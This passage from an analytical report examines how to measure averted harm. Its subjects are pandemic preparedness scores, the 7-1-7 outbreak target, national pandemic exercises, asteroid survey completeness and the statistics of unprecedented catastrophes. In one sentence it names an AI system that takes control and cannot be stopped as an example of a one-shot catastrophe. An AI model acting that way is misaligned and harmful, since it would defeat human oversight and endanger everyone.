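The corrected result depends on whose estimate of excess deaths is right. Ledesma and colleagues used figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle. When they used WHO's or The Economist's estimates instead, the relation between the index and mortality disappeared. For countries that score below 40, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times as high as WHO's.

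Ledesma and colleagues suspect that WHO and The Economist rely too heavily on reported deaths, which can be far too low in these countries. They cite a study in Zambia that found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count. They may be right, but almost every country in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia lacks the necessary records, so all three groups had to estimate deaths with a statistical model. So for much of the world, the test compares a readiness score with modelled deaths, and nobody can yet say which model is best.

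The overall result is also statistically weaker than it looks. Because Ledesma and colleagues tested 57 measures, they set a stricter significance threshold of p = 0.0009. After they adjusted for income, the overall index had a p-value of 0.0015, above that threshold. Several of the researchers also worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative or Brown University, which help produce the index.

The risk environment category passed the stricter threshold, and it was the only category whose relation to mortality held under all three sets of estimates. It may also help explain the American result. The United States came first overall, but among 57 high-income countries it ranked 30th for risk environment and had only the 41st-lowest mortality ratio.

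Wealthier countries tend to have more effective governments, so the index may mostly measure how developed a country is. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 59 countries with complete monthly death records, so they didn't have to model missing deaths. Across all 59, higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When advanced and emerging economies were analyzed separately, the relation was weaker, and in most years it wasn't statistically significant in either group. Advanced economies scored about 10 points higher on average and had lower excess mortality early in the pandemic. Pooling the two groups would therefore link higher scores to lower mortality even if scores were unrelated to mortality within each group.

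This doesn't prove that preparedness had no effect. Splitting 59 countries in two leaves few in each group and a narrower range of scores, so a modest benefit would be hard to detect. Because money buys laboratories and hospitals, an analysis that adjusts for wealth may also remove some of the effect of preparedness.

Wealth also complicates the evidence for the JEE. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases* found that the scores of 96 countries had little predictive value for COVID-19 deaths, but higher scores went with lower mortality from other infections. *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* reported a median score of 75% of the maximum in high-income countries and 37% in lower-middle-income ones. Richer countries have fewer deaths from infection for many reasons besides their readiness for an outbreak.

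In *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) argue that critics shouldn't judge the scores by whether they predict deaths, because the scores are meant to identify gaps. In their view, the capacities the scores record are necessary but not sufficient. A country also needs competent leaders and public trust, and other governments can't hold it accountable for lacking those.

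That is a fair account of what the scores are for, but they still need to be tested. If a capacity is necessary, countries without it should do badly, even if some countries with it do badly too. If every capacity is necessary, a country's lowest scores should matter more than its average. A funder who accepts this defence should therefore ignore the overall ranking and look at the specific capacities a country lacks.

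### Plans that count as capacity

Readiness scores count documents because documents are easy to find. The GHS Index uses only public evidence, so a government can raise its score by publishing an untested plan, while a country with experienced staff and no published plan may score badly. GAO's *After-Action Findings and COVID-19 Response Revealed Opportunities to Strengthen Preparedness* (2021) describes a range of plans that US federal agencies had developed for major biological incidents before COVID-19 arrived.

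Ledesma and colleagues' results for individual indicators give little support to counting plans as a measure of readiness. After adjusting for income, they could not distinguish the effect of having a national emergency plan from zero. The same was true of holding exercises to test plans, although that estimate was very uncertain. A country can also hold an exercise without correcting the faults it finds.

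The problem gets worse when a score becomes a target. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Once people are rewarded for improving a measure, they find the cheapest way to improve it, and it stops measuring what it used to. Suppose a health ministry can gain a point by writing a laboratory strategy, which costs $50,000, or by training technicians in every province, which costs $5 million. If donors or ministers look only at the score, the ministry has a strong incentive to write the strategy. AI company ratings that give credit for published safety policies create the same incentive.

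A ministry may also have a reason to prefer a low score in an area where it wants money. Stoto and colleagues note that governments use JEE results to attract help from donors. An evaluator who sees a score change should check what else changed, such as how long a laboratory takes to return a result.

### Timing the response to real outbreaks

The 7-1-7 target measures performance instead of capacity. A country meets it by detecting an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notifying public health authorities within one day of detection, and completing seven early actions within seven days of notification. These include starting an investigation, confirming the cause in a laboratory, and beginning to protect the affected community.

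*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) was the first multi-country study of the target. Officials in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda reconstructed the dates for 41 events between 2018 and 2022. Detection met its target in 22 events, notification in 29 and response in 20. Only 11 events, or 27%, met all three targets.

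Results varied widely by disease. Six of the 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fevers, such as Lassa fever, met the full target, but none of the 10 outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases, such as measles, did. The median time to complete the early actions in those 10 outbreaks was 31 days.

The method's main advantage is that it also identifies the causes of delay, which are more useful to a ministry than a score of 3 out of 5. The most common cause of slow detection was that health workers didn't suspect the disease, and the most common obstacle to a fast response was a shortage of money or other resources. Bochner and colleagues cite a Nigerian fund for investigating outbreaks that cut the median time to respond from six days to two.

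Bochner and colleagues also compared the JEE's indicators with the 291 obstacles and aids that officials named. Forty of these, including conflict, poor mobile phone coverage and public distrust, had no matching indicator. Of the 208 to which they could assign a JEE level, 169 needed a level of 4 or 5. The average score in the 96 countries was 2.7. Many governments could therefore gain a point or two on the JEE before their outbreak response improved much.

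Thailand has since used the target on a far larger scale. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers 1,435 events between January 2024 and June 2025. The full target was met in 50% of all events but in none of those in hotels. Thai officials met the detection target in 85% of events, the notification target in 73% and the response target in 83%. If success at each stage were independent, about 52% of events would meet all three targets, so about half of events can miss the full target even if no stage performs very badly.

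The Thai figure of 50% doesn't show that Thailand performed nearly twice as well as the five earlier countries, because the studies selected events differently. The Thai study assessed every event that met the national criteria, whereas Bochner and colleagues let countries choose events that represented their main risks and had usable data. Officials in the five countries also judged their own performance. When the date for one of the seven actions was missing, Bochner and colleagues used the latest date available, which could make a slow response look faster.

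Better surveillance can lower a country's score for detecting outbreaks on time. Suppose a country finds ten outbreaks a year, eight of them on time. It then hires more staff, who find another ten that it used to miss, all of them late. The share detected on time falls from 80% to 40%, although the country now finds twice as many outbreaks. Officials who have to meet a target for this share therefore have an incentive not to look for more outbreaks.

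Speed is also only a proxy for averted harm. Bochner and colleagues propose studying whether faster responses reduce illness and deaths, but they didn't test this. Three of them had helped to propose the target in 2021, so an independent test would be particularly valuable. In *7-1-7*, Mayigane, Vedrasco and Chungong (2023), writing from WHO, recommend using the target alongside fuller reviews of what happened during an outbreak.

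### Announced exercises and covert tests

Many countries rarely face a large outbreak, so they stage one. Organisers usually proceed as follows:

1. Set objectives that participants could fail to meet. "Hospitals can get masks from the national stockpile within 48 hours" is better than "improve coordination".
2. Write a scenario and a timed list of scripted events. On the second morning, for example, three hospitals report that they have one day's masks left.
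3. Send observers to record what participants do and how long they take.
4. Compare performance with the objectives in an after-action report.
5. Give someone responsibility for correcting each fault, with a deadline.
6. Repeat the exercise to see whether the fault has gone.

The first four steps produce a document, and only the last two can reduce harm. A government that counts exercises, as DHS does for BioWatch, does not find out whether those last two steps took place.

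Participants usually know when an exercise will happen, so they can reread the plan and make sure the right people are at work. The results therefore show roughly how well they can perform when ready. Exercises are good for finding out that two agencies each think they are in charge, but they are a poor way to estimate how staff would respond to an emergency on an ordinary day.

A covert test measures how staff perform without advance warning. In 2015, undercover testers from the DHS inspector general's office tried to take banned items through screening at dozens of US airports. CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* reports that they succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. ABC News published the figure first and officials confirmed it to CNN, but the inspector general's own results remain classified. If the 70 attempts were a random sample of similar attempts, the screeners'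 true detection rate would probably be between 1% and 12%.

TSA, which employs the screeners, had already defended itself against such results in 2013, when its then head, John Pistole, told Congress that the testers were like "super terrorists" because they knew exactly what the screeners would look for, according to Good Morning America's *Undercover DHS tests find widespread security failures*. The number is therefore a failure rate against well-informed attackers, and screeners would probably catch careless ones more often. But TSA most needs to stop attackers who have studied the checkpoints.

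Covert tests lose their value if the people being judged run them, as the flattering results of TSA's local testers showed. The Council on Foreign Relations concludes that the tests should be independent and unannounced, and should imitate a motivated adversary. It adds that the institution must be willing to hear bad news and plan how to fix the weaknesses. After the 2015 tests, Roth told senators he was hopeful that TSA's days of "sweeping its problems under the rug" were ending.

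A health department could test a hospital covertly by sending in an actor faking the symptoms of a dangerous infection, but nobody can rehearse a national pandemic response in secret, because it involves thousands of people. Governments therefore have to rely on announced exercises for the emergencies that worry them most.

### Two influenza exercises before COVID-19

In October 2016 the British government held Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe influenza pandemic. The exercise showed that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient to cope with one. Officials corrected some of the faults. For example, they drafted emergency legislation that ministers later drew on for the Coronavirus Act 2020. Other work stalled when the government moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

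The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion in 2019. In the scenario, a new influenza virus spread from China and was expected to make 110 million Americans ill. According to a City of Chicago presentation (2019), HHS staff talked through the scenario in January, and officials in Chicago and Illinois did the same in April. A federal seminar followed in May. From August 13 to 16, federal, state and local officials, companies and other organisations took part in a functional exercise, in which people carry out their own jobs in response to simulated events.

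HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) begins its key findings with legal authority, funding and planning. Participants were unsure which agency was responsible for what, and the supply of medical equipment could not have met demand. HuffPost, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that the Trump administration took little action on many of the lessons.

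Some of that criticism is a little harsh. HHS dated its report January 2020, the same month WHO issued its first situation report on the new coronavirus. Nobody could have built mask factories in the five months after the exercise, but officials could have settled who was in charge. Britain had less excuse, because it had more than three years between Cygnus and the pandemic.

Both exercises also rehearsed the wrong disease. British planners assumed that they could not stop a new influenza virus, so they prepared to cope with widespread illness rather than to test people and trace their contacts on a huge scale. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* describes criticism of the government for using an influenza plan to shape its early response to COVID-19. Sally Davies, a former chief medical officer, said she regretted the reliance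 on that plan.

But the choice of virus explains only part of the failure. Confusion over responsibilities and a shortage of protective equipment would do damage in any respiratory pandemic, and Crimson Contagion had revealed both. The exercise worked in those respects, but the government didn't correct the faults in time.

The GHS Index had ranked the UK second in the world. In July 2024, the independent UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its findings on the country's preparedness. Its *Report and Recommendations In Brief* concludes that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic and had failed to learn enough from earlier exercises.

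The Inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. According to its *Inquiry Recommendations*, each exercise should test every stage, from the first outbreak to multiple waves over several years. After any civil emergency exercise, each of the UK's four governments should publish a report within three months and a plan for acting on the findings within six months. The governments should also keep these documents in one online archive, which would let outsiders check whether a fault found in one exercise turns up again in the next.

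### Exercise Pegasus

Britain's next national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, took place on September 18, October 9 and October 30, 2025, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records. Thousands of participants across the UK responded to a simulated outbreak of a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The three days covered the outbreak's emergence, containment and mitigation.

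This design answers some of the criticism of the earlier exercises, because the virus was not influenza and participants had to try to contain it before it spread widely. But three separate days of exercises can't show how hospitals and ministries would cope with repeated waves over several years. The government says the lessons will apply to other diseases, including those that spread in other ways. This is plausible for communication between agencies, but less so for masks or school closures, whose value depends on how a virus spreads and whom it harms.

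In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the government planned a final phase of Pegasus, on recovery, for the summer (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In its *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which replaces the 2011 influenza strategy and draws on early findings from Pegasus, the UK government promises the full report for winter 2026, more than a year after the third exercise day. The government can reply that the exercise ends only with the recovery phase, but officials would still have spent that year correcting faults, or not correcting them, without a full public list to check their progress against.

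## Measuring retired risk in asteroid surveys

Astronomers can list many of the asteroids that could strike Earth, which pandemic planners can't do for the viruses that will emerge over the next century. Astronomers search the sky for objects whose orbits come close to Earth's, compute where each will be for about the next hundred years, and check whether any will hit.

An asteroid survey shows which known asteroids will miss Earth over a given period, and it would give warning of one that won't. The survey can't prevent a collision itself, but with enough warning a space agency might. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) cites NASA's DART mission, which changed the speed of an asteroid about 150 metres wide by 2.6 millimetres a second. A change that small needs years or decades to turn a hit into a miss.

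*Survey completeness* is the share of an estimated population of hazardous objects that astronomers have found. They *retire* part of the impact risk when they find an object and show that its orbit is safe. The remaining risk, called *residual risk*, comes mostly from undiscovered objects.

Retiring a risk is different from averting harm. An asteroid on a safe orbit would miss Earth whether or not anyone discovered it, so discovering it saves no lives. A survey helps avert harm only if it finds an object that is going to hit Earth and people then deflect it or evacuate the area. Until that happens, the survey's benefit is knowledge of which objects don't threaten Earth.

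### Two American goals

The older of the United States' two goals, called Spaceguard, was to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids over 1 km across. Astronomers reached it around 2010. Asteroids this large can cause extinctions worldwide and account for about 90% of the risk from impacts, according to *The NEO Surveyor Near-Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (Grav, Mainzer and colleagues, 2023).

In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects over 140 metres by the end of 2020. Study teams working for NASA concluded in 2003, and again in 2017, that 140 metres was the right threshold. NASA's *New Report Assesses Status of Detecting Near-Earth Asteroids* says the second team estimated that there were about 25,000 such objects, of which astronomers had found just under 8,000. The team calculated that completing the catalogue would remove 99% of the risk to people from an asteroid that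 arrives without warning. NASA missed the 2020 deadline, as it had expected to.

### Estimating how many asteroids exist

To measure completeness, astronomers need to know how many asteroids there are, including the ones they haven't seen. They estimate this in four steps:

1. Count the asteroids that telescopes have detected, grouped by brightness and orbit.
2. Work out what share of each group the telescopes should have detected by now.
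3. Divide the count by that share to estimate how many exist.
4. Add up the groups, and divide the number of known objects by the total.

For the second step, Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2023), in *NEOMOD 2*, listed the catalogued asteroids that should have been in view in each set of images from a telescope in Arizona and checked how many the software had picked up. If 100 asteroids of a certain brightness were in view and the software found 70, the probability of detection was 70%. They repeated this for each night because observing conditions vary. They also corrected for fast-moving asteroids, which leave faint streaks that the software can miss.

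A telescope gets many chances to see the same asteroid. Tricarico (2016), in *The near-Earth asteroid population from two decades of observations*, combines the chances as follows:

*C* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…

Here *p*₁ is the probability of detecting an asteroid on the first night, *p*₂ on the second, and so on, and *C* is the probability of detecting it on at least one night. An asteroid with a 20% chance on each of ten nights has an 89% chance of being found. Tricarico ran about a million simulated orbits through the records of nine surveys to calculate *C* for each type of orbit. If astronomers know of 90 objects in a group for which *C* is 60%, he estimates that the group contains 150.

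The division fails for groups in which astronomers have found no asteroids, because zero divided by any share is zero. A group might contain dozens of asteroids on orbits where telescopes can hardly ever detect them, and the formula would count none. In Tricarico's simulations, this made the total too low when *C* varied widely between groups. He fixed the problem by merging groups, but the estimate then depends somewhat on which groups he merges.

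Estimates of the number of objects over about 1 km agree well. Tricarico estimates 920, and Nesvorný and colleagues estimate 936, give or take 29. Tricarico also checked his model, which used observations up to August 2014, against new discoveries. It closely matched the orbits of the large asteroids known 18 months later, although most of those were already in the catalogue in August 2014.

Grav and colleagues counted 853 known objects of this size in 2023, which is 91% of 936. The percentage is rough because astronomers infer size from brightness, and a recent revision of the brightness figures had moved about 100 asteroids out of the class. *Parameter resolution of near-Earth asteroids using LISA* (2026) gives 88%, and *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026) gives about 95%. The share of large asteroids still undiscovered is 12% under the first of these two estimates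 and about 5% under the second, so the residual risk is more than twice as high under the first.

### The re-detection method

Tricarico credits Harris and D'Abramo with a simpler way to estimate completeness. Suppose a survey detects 200 large asteroids this year, and 190 of them were already in the catalogue. If those 200 are a fair sample, the catalogue contains about 95% of all large asteroids. With a sample this size, chance alone could shift the estimate by about three percentage points either way.

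The method overestimates the catalogue's completeness if the same asteroids are hard to see every year. Suppose there are 1,000 asteroids. Of these, 900 are easy to see, and astronomers know 95% of them, or 855. The other 100 are hard to see, and astronomers know only ten. If this year's 200 sightings are all of easy asteroids, 190 will be in the catalogue and the estimate will be 95%, although astronomers know only 86.5% of the whole population. More years of the same survey won't reveal the error, because it will keep missing the same asteroids.

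Tricarico found that some asteroids are much harder to detect because their orbital periods are nearly in step with Earth's, so they keep returning to positions where telescopes see them poorly. The best remedy is a telescope that searches in a different way. If it finds many large asteroids missing from the catalogue, the old estimate of the catalogue's completeness was too high.

### From completeness to residual risk

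If no known object is on course to hit Earth, and unknown objects are as likely to hit as known ones, the calculation is short:

residual risk = impact rate × (1 − completeness)

Suppose an object over 1 km wide strikes Earth once in 500,000 years on average. If astronomers know 95% of these objects and none of those is on course to hit Earth, the residual risk is 1 in 10 million a year. If they really know only 86.5%, as in the hypothetical population, the risk is 1 in 3.7 million a year.

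To retire an asteroid's risk, astronomers need to find it and determine its orbit. Grav and colleagues report that astronomers had observed almost half of the known near-Earth asteroids for less than seven days, which leaves those asteroids "basically lost". The ESA NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026) listed 40,529 known near-Earth asteroids and 1,894 objects with some chance of hitting Earth, usually a very small one. Retirement is also temporary, since the computed orbits cover only about a century.

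A single completeness figure for all sizes would mislead, because one large impact can do far more damage than many small ones. Grav and colleagues attribute 90% of the original risk to objects over 1 km, and the 2017 team's 99% figure suggests that objects between 140 metres and 1 km account for roughly another 9%. The following illustrative table combines those shares with the completeness figures in *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons*. It assumes that the paper's 10% completeness for objects of 45 to 140 metres applies to everything under 140 metres.

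| Size | Share of original risk | Share found | Risk retired | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 km | 90% | 95% | 85.5% | 4.5% |
| 140 m to 1 km | 9% | 40% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| Under 140 m | 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Total | 100% | | 89.2% | 10.8% |

Astronomers have therefore retired almost nine-tenths of the risk, although they haven't found most of the asteroids. Half of the remaining risk is in the middle row, which is why the second goal makes sense. But finding a large asteroid retires far more risk than finding one from the middle row. Finding another 3% of the large ones, or about 28 objects, would retire 2.7 points of the original risk. Astronomers would have to find about 12,000 asteroids from the middle row to retire 4.5 points.

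The number of discoveries is a poor measure of this progress. Grav and colleagues report that yearly discoveries rose from 991 in 2012 to 3,189 in 2022, but most of the increase came from small objects. Discoveries in the range that includes most objects between 140 metres and 1 km rose only from 480 to 725, and discoveries of objects over about 1 km fell from 15 to 4.

### How many objects over 140 metres are missing

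Grav and colleagues estimate that astronomers have found about 38% of the near-Earth asteroids over 140 metres. Nugent and colleagues compare this with two other estimates, of about 47% and 55%. They divide the 10,502 known objects by the average, 46%, to get a population of 22,800. Using 38% instead would give about 27,600, and 55% would give about 19,100. The highest and lowest estimates of the number still undiscovered therefore differ by about 8,500.

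Part of the difficulty is that most telescopes measure reflected sunlight, and a large dark asteroid can look as bright as a small pale one. Astronomers convert brightness to diameter with this formula:

diameter in km = 1329 × 10^(−0.2*H*) / √*a*

An asteroid's absolute magnitude, *H*, measures its brightness, with higher numbers for fainter objects. The traditional cutoff for 140 metres is *H* = 22, which assumes that the asteroid reflects 14% of the light that reaches it. But asteroids reflect anywhere from about 2% to 60%. At *H* = 22, one that reflects 3% is about 305 metres across, and one that reflects 60% is about 68 metres across. At the same density and speed, the darker one would hit with about 90 times the energy.

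Grav and colleagues use a fainter cutoff, *H* = 23, to allow for dark asteroids. They estimate that existing surveys would have to find another 22,000 objects above that brightness to meet the goal set by Congress. At 731 a year, this would take more than 30 years, and the rate will probably fall as fewer easy-to-find objects remain.

The impact rate is even less certain than the number of asteroids. Nugent and colleagues simulated 5 million asteroids for 150 years, and three of them hit Earth. Scaled to 22,800 real objects, this gives one impact in about 11,000 years. They tested the effect of two or four hits, but that range is too narrow, because a standard 95% interval based on three hits runs from about one impact in 4,000 years to one in 53,000. The NEOMOD 2 estimate, a 4.5% chance of an impact over this millennium, is about half the simulated rate and well within that interval.

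Nugent and colleagues say that one could regard 38% to 55% of this risk as retired. At their average of 46%, the residual risk is about 1 in 20,000 a year. Using either of the other completeness figures changes this estimate by less than a fifth, but using the NEOMOD 2 impact rate halves it.

They also argue that the undiscovered asteroids probably have orbits like those of the known ones, because estimates of the impact rate have stayed broadly similar since the 1950s while discoveries have multiplied. This is some reassurance, but the estimates they list since then range from 1 in 100,000 a year to 1 in 2,000, which is wide enough that a modest hidden population could go unnoticed.

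### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across, on December 27, 2024. On January 27 its estimated chance of hitting Earth in 2032 passed 1%, and two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations its first formal warning, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The estimate peaked at 3.1%, as Strickland (2026) reports in *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon*. Further observations soon ruled out an Earth impact in 2032 but left about a 4% chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon.

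To calculate an impact probability, researchers generate many orbits that fit the observations and follow each one forward in time. *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) used 10,000 orbits, of which 426 hit the Moon, giving a probability of 4.26%.

An impact probability can rise even when the best estimate is a miss. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the Moon that show why. In 2025, the best estimate was about 8,500 km from the nearest path that would hit the Moon, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. The paths that would hit filled a band about 2,600 km wide, which contains about 4% of the probability on a normal curve.

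If new observations had reduced the standard deviation to 9,000 km without moving the best estimate, the chance of a hit would have risen to about 6.5%, because most of the paths they ruled out would have been farther away than the Moon. With a standard deviation of 2,000 km, the band would have been more than four standard deviations from the best estimate, and the chance would have fallen to about 1 in 100,000.

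In February 2026, observations by the James Webb Space Telescope showed that the asteroid will miss the Moon by about 22,900 km. They cut the standard deviation to 720 km and moved the best estimate of the asteroid's path farther from the Moon. De Wit and colleagues also ruled out any impact on Earth for the next 100 years. Without Webb, astronomers would have had to wait until 2028 to see the asteroid again.

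The 3.1% estimate wasn't a mistake. If astronomers' probabilities are accurate, about 97 of every 100 asteroids that reach a 3% impact probability will turn out to be harmless. Checking that accuracy directly would take many such cases, but ESA's newsletter describes this as the first serious threat since the asteroid Apophis two decades earlier. Astronomers can at least resolve each warning by observing the asteroid again, whereas BioWatch officials have to investigate an alarm without a reliable way to settle it.

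### Rubin and NEO Surveyor

Two new telescopes should find many of the missing asteroids. One of them, the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, began its ten-year survey on June 29, 2026. In *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory*, the Planetary Society expects the telescope to raise the share of near-Earth asteroids larger than 140 metres that astronomers have found from about 40% to 70%. Kurlander, Bernardinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield*, forecast that the number of known near-Earth objects of all sizes will reach about 127,000 by the end of the survey.

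That forecast depends on NEOMOD3, a later version of the population model. If the model overestimates the number of asteroids of some kind, Rubin will find fewer than expected. Fireball counts provide an independent check for small objects, which hit the atmosphere often enough for people to count them. *Predictions of Imminent Earth Impactors Discovered by LSST* (2026) cites a roughly tenfold difference between the impact rate from fireballs and the rate from NEOMOD3 at about 10 metres. That is the smallest size for which the model uses real data, so the difference doesn't show that the model is wrong at 140 metres, where impacts are too rare for the same check.

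NASA's NEO Surveyor, a space telescope, will detect asteroids by their heat. Dark asteroids are easier to find this way, and astronomers can estimate their size without guessing how much light they reflect. The telescope will also search closer to the Sun, where ground-based telescopes have difficulty. Grav and colleagues expect that about 76% of near-Earth asteroids larger than 140 metres will have been found by the end of its five-year survey, assuming that no other telescope finds anything new before launch.

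In 2023, NEO Surveyor was scheduled to launch in September 2027. Its sunshade arrived for assembly ahead of schedule in May 2026, and technicians inspected it in July, according to NASA's *NEO Surveyor's Sunshade Gets Inspected*.

Neither forecast reaches 90%, and adding the two gains would count many asteroids twice. As a rough illustration, if the two telescopes' chances of finding a missing asteroid were independent, completeness would reach about 88%. The figure will probably be lower if the same orbits are hard for both telescopes to search, so NASA may still fall short of the 2020 goal in 2036.

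### Why completeness works for asteroids

The method works because three conditions hold:

- The population is finite, and astronomers can sample it. Asteroids stay in orbit for long enough that a catalogue doesn't go out of date in a few years.
- The physics is well known. Gravity determines nearly all of an asteroid's path. De Wit and colleagues checked how much sunlight might push 2024 YR4 off course, and found that it widened the uncertainty for 2032 by only 5%.
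- There is no adversary. An asteroid doesn't change its orbit after someone finds it, or hide from the next survey.

Even in asteroid surveys, completeness covers only the population that astronomers chose to count. NEOMOD 2 leaves out objects whose semimajor axis (roughly, the average radius of the orbit) is more than 4.2 times Earth's distance from the Sun. These include long-period comets, which spend most of their time far beyond the planets and may not return for thousands of years. Astronomers could find every asteroid in the model and still get little warning of such a comet. Objects from other star systems are also missing, though Nugent and colleagues knew of only two when they wrote.

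The 140-metre threshold also leaves out smaller objects. 2024 YR4, at 60 metres, would not have counted towards the goal set by Congress, although an asteroid that size could devastate a city.

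## Why the methods fail for unprecedented, one-shot catastrophes

An asteroid that destroyed a city would leave astronomers elsewhere to study the impact and improve the next survey. A *one-shot catastrophe* is a harm with no precedent that would leave little or no chance to learn and try again. Examples might be an engineered pandemic that kills most people, or an AI system that takes control and that nobody can stop. Estimates of averted burden depend on four things, and a one-shot catastrophe can remove all of them:

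| What the estimate needs | Where evaluators have it | What happens with a one-shot catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| An observed base rate | Measles cases before the vaccine | The event has never occurred |
| A comparison group | States that didn't raise their tobacco tax | The whole world is exposed at once |
| Repeated outcomes | Breaches at thousands of firms | There is one outcome at most |
| Someone left to count | Death registers | Possibly nobody |

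Only extinction completely removes the last of these, but losing the other three is enough to make the subtraction *C* − *O* impossible to check. Evaluators can assess asteroid surveys without most of the four only because astronomers can list the hazards.

### What quiet years can show

Surgeons meet a mild version of the problem when a new operation has never gone badly wrong. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind them that if a complication hasn't occurred in *n* patients, its true risk could still be as high as about 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*. For a yearly risk *p*, the chance of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest risk that leaves at least a 5% chance of so long a quiet run is:

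upper 95% bound on *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a catastrophe has not happened in *n* years, the 95% upper confidence bound on its yearly risk is about 3/*n*, an approximation that is good when *n* is above 30. After 100 years without a catastrophe, the yearly risk could still be 3%, and getting the bound down to 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 years without one.

The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed the event. When a study reports that a drug had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

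Evaluators can badly misjudge a risk if they use the upper bound as an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe how Smith's newborn daughter became the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Their best estimate of the test's false positive rate, 1 in 14,000, gave a 5.3% chance that she had the disorder. Using the upper bound of 3/13,000 might seem cautious, but it lowered that chance to 1.8%, about a third as high.

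The same mistake can make a programme look far too good. The upper bound on the yearly chance of a large biological attack is about 12%. If an evaluator treated that as the actual chance, BioWatch would seem to break even by saving about 90 lives per detection. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, it needs to save 10,900 lives per detection.

When no event has occurred, the risk estimate also depends heavily on what the evaluator believed beforehand. Winkler and colleagues discuss a new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the reaction rate. But an older agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, and an evaluator who starts from that figure gets a bound of about 0.11%. For an unprecedented catastrophe, evaluators have no comparable earlier rate to start from.

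Quiet years are even less useful for deciding whether research has reduced a risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, and that a research programme may have halved this to 0.5%. Twenty quiet years then follow:

- If the research worked, the chance of 20 quiet years was 0.995^20, or 90.5%.
- If it didn't, the chance was 0.99^20, or 81.8%.

A run of years without a catastrophe is therefore only 1.1 times as likely if the research worked as if it didn't. An evaluator who was initially 50% confident that it worked should now be about 52.5% confident. Even if the research had eliminated the risk entirely, the ratio would be only 1.2.

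It would take about 595 years without the catastrophe to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the research had halved the risk. Even if the research had halved it, to 0.5% a year, there would be only about a 5% chance of going that long without the catastrophe. A catastrophe in the first year would also be weak evidence. It would favour "it didn't work" by only 2 to 1, because the research was only meant to halve the risk.

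Cybersecurity researchers face similar odds for each firm, but they can study thousands of firms at once. Researchers who study global catastrophes have only one world to observe, so they gain only one year of data each year.

### Why testing can't establish extreme reliability

Engineers who can't wait centuries might test a system intensively before anyone relies on it. This works for moderate claims about reliability, but aviation authorities want some kinds of catastrophic failure to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this demand reasonable because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

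Suppose a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and the evaluator began with no view about its reliability. Littlewood and Strigini derive this formula:

chance of running another *t* hours without failure = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

The program therefore has only a one in two chance of running as long again without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through the next million. To have an even chance of running a billion hours without failure, it must already have run a billion, or about 114,000 years, without one.

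Testing many copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not by enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing per ten-hour flight. They calculate that seeing one failure would take an average of 1,141,550 years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and they note that budgets rarely allow more than ten.

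Engineers also fix the faults they find, so another method is to extrapolate from the improvement in reliability. Butler and Finelli tried this with test data from six programs. For one of them, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining ones cause failures too rarely for almost any test to detect.

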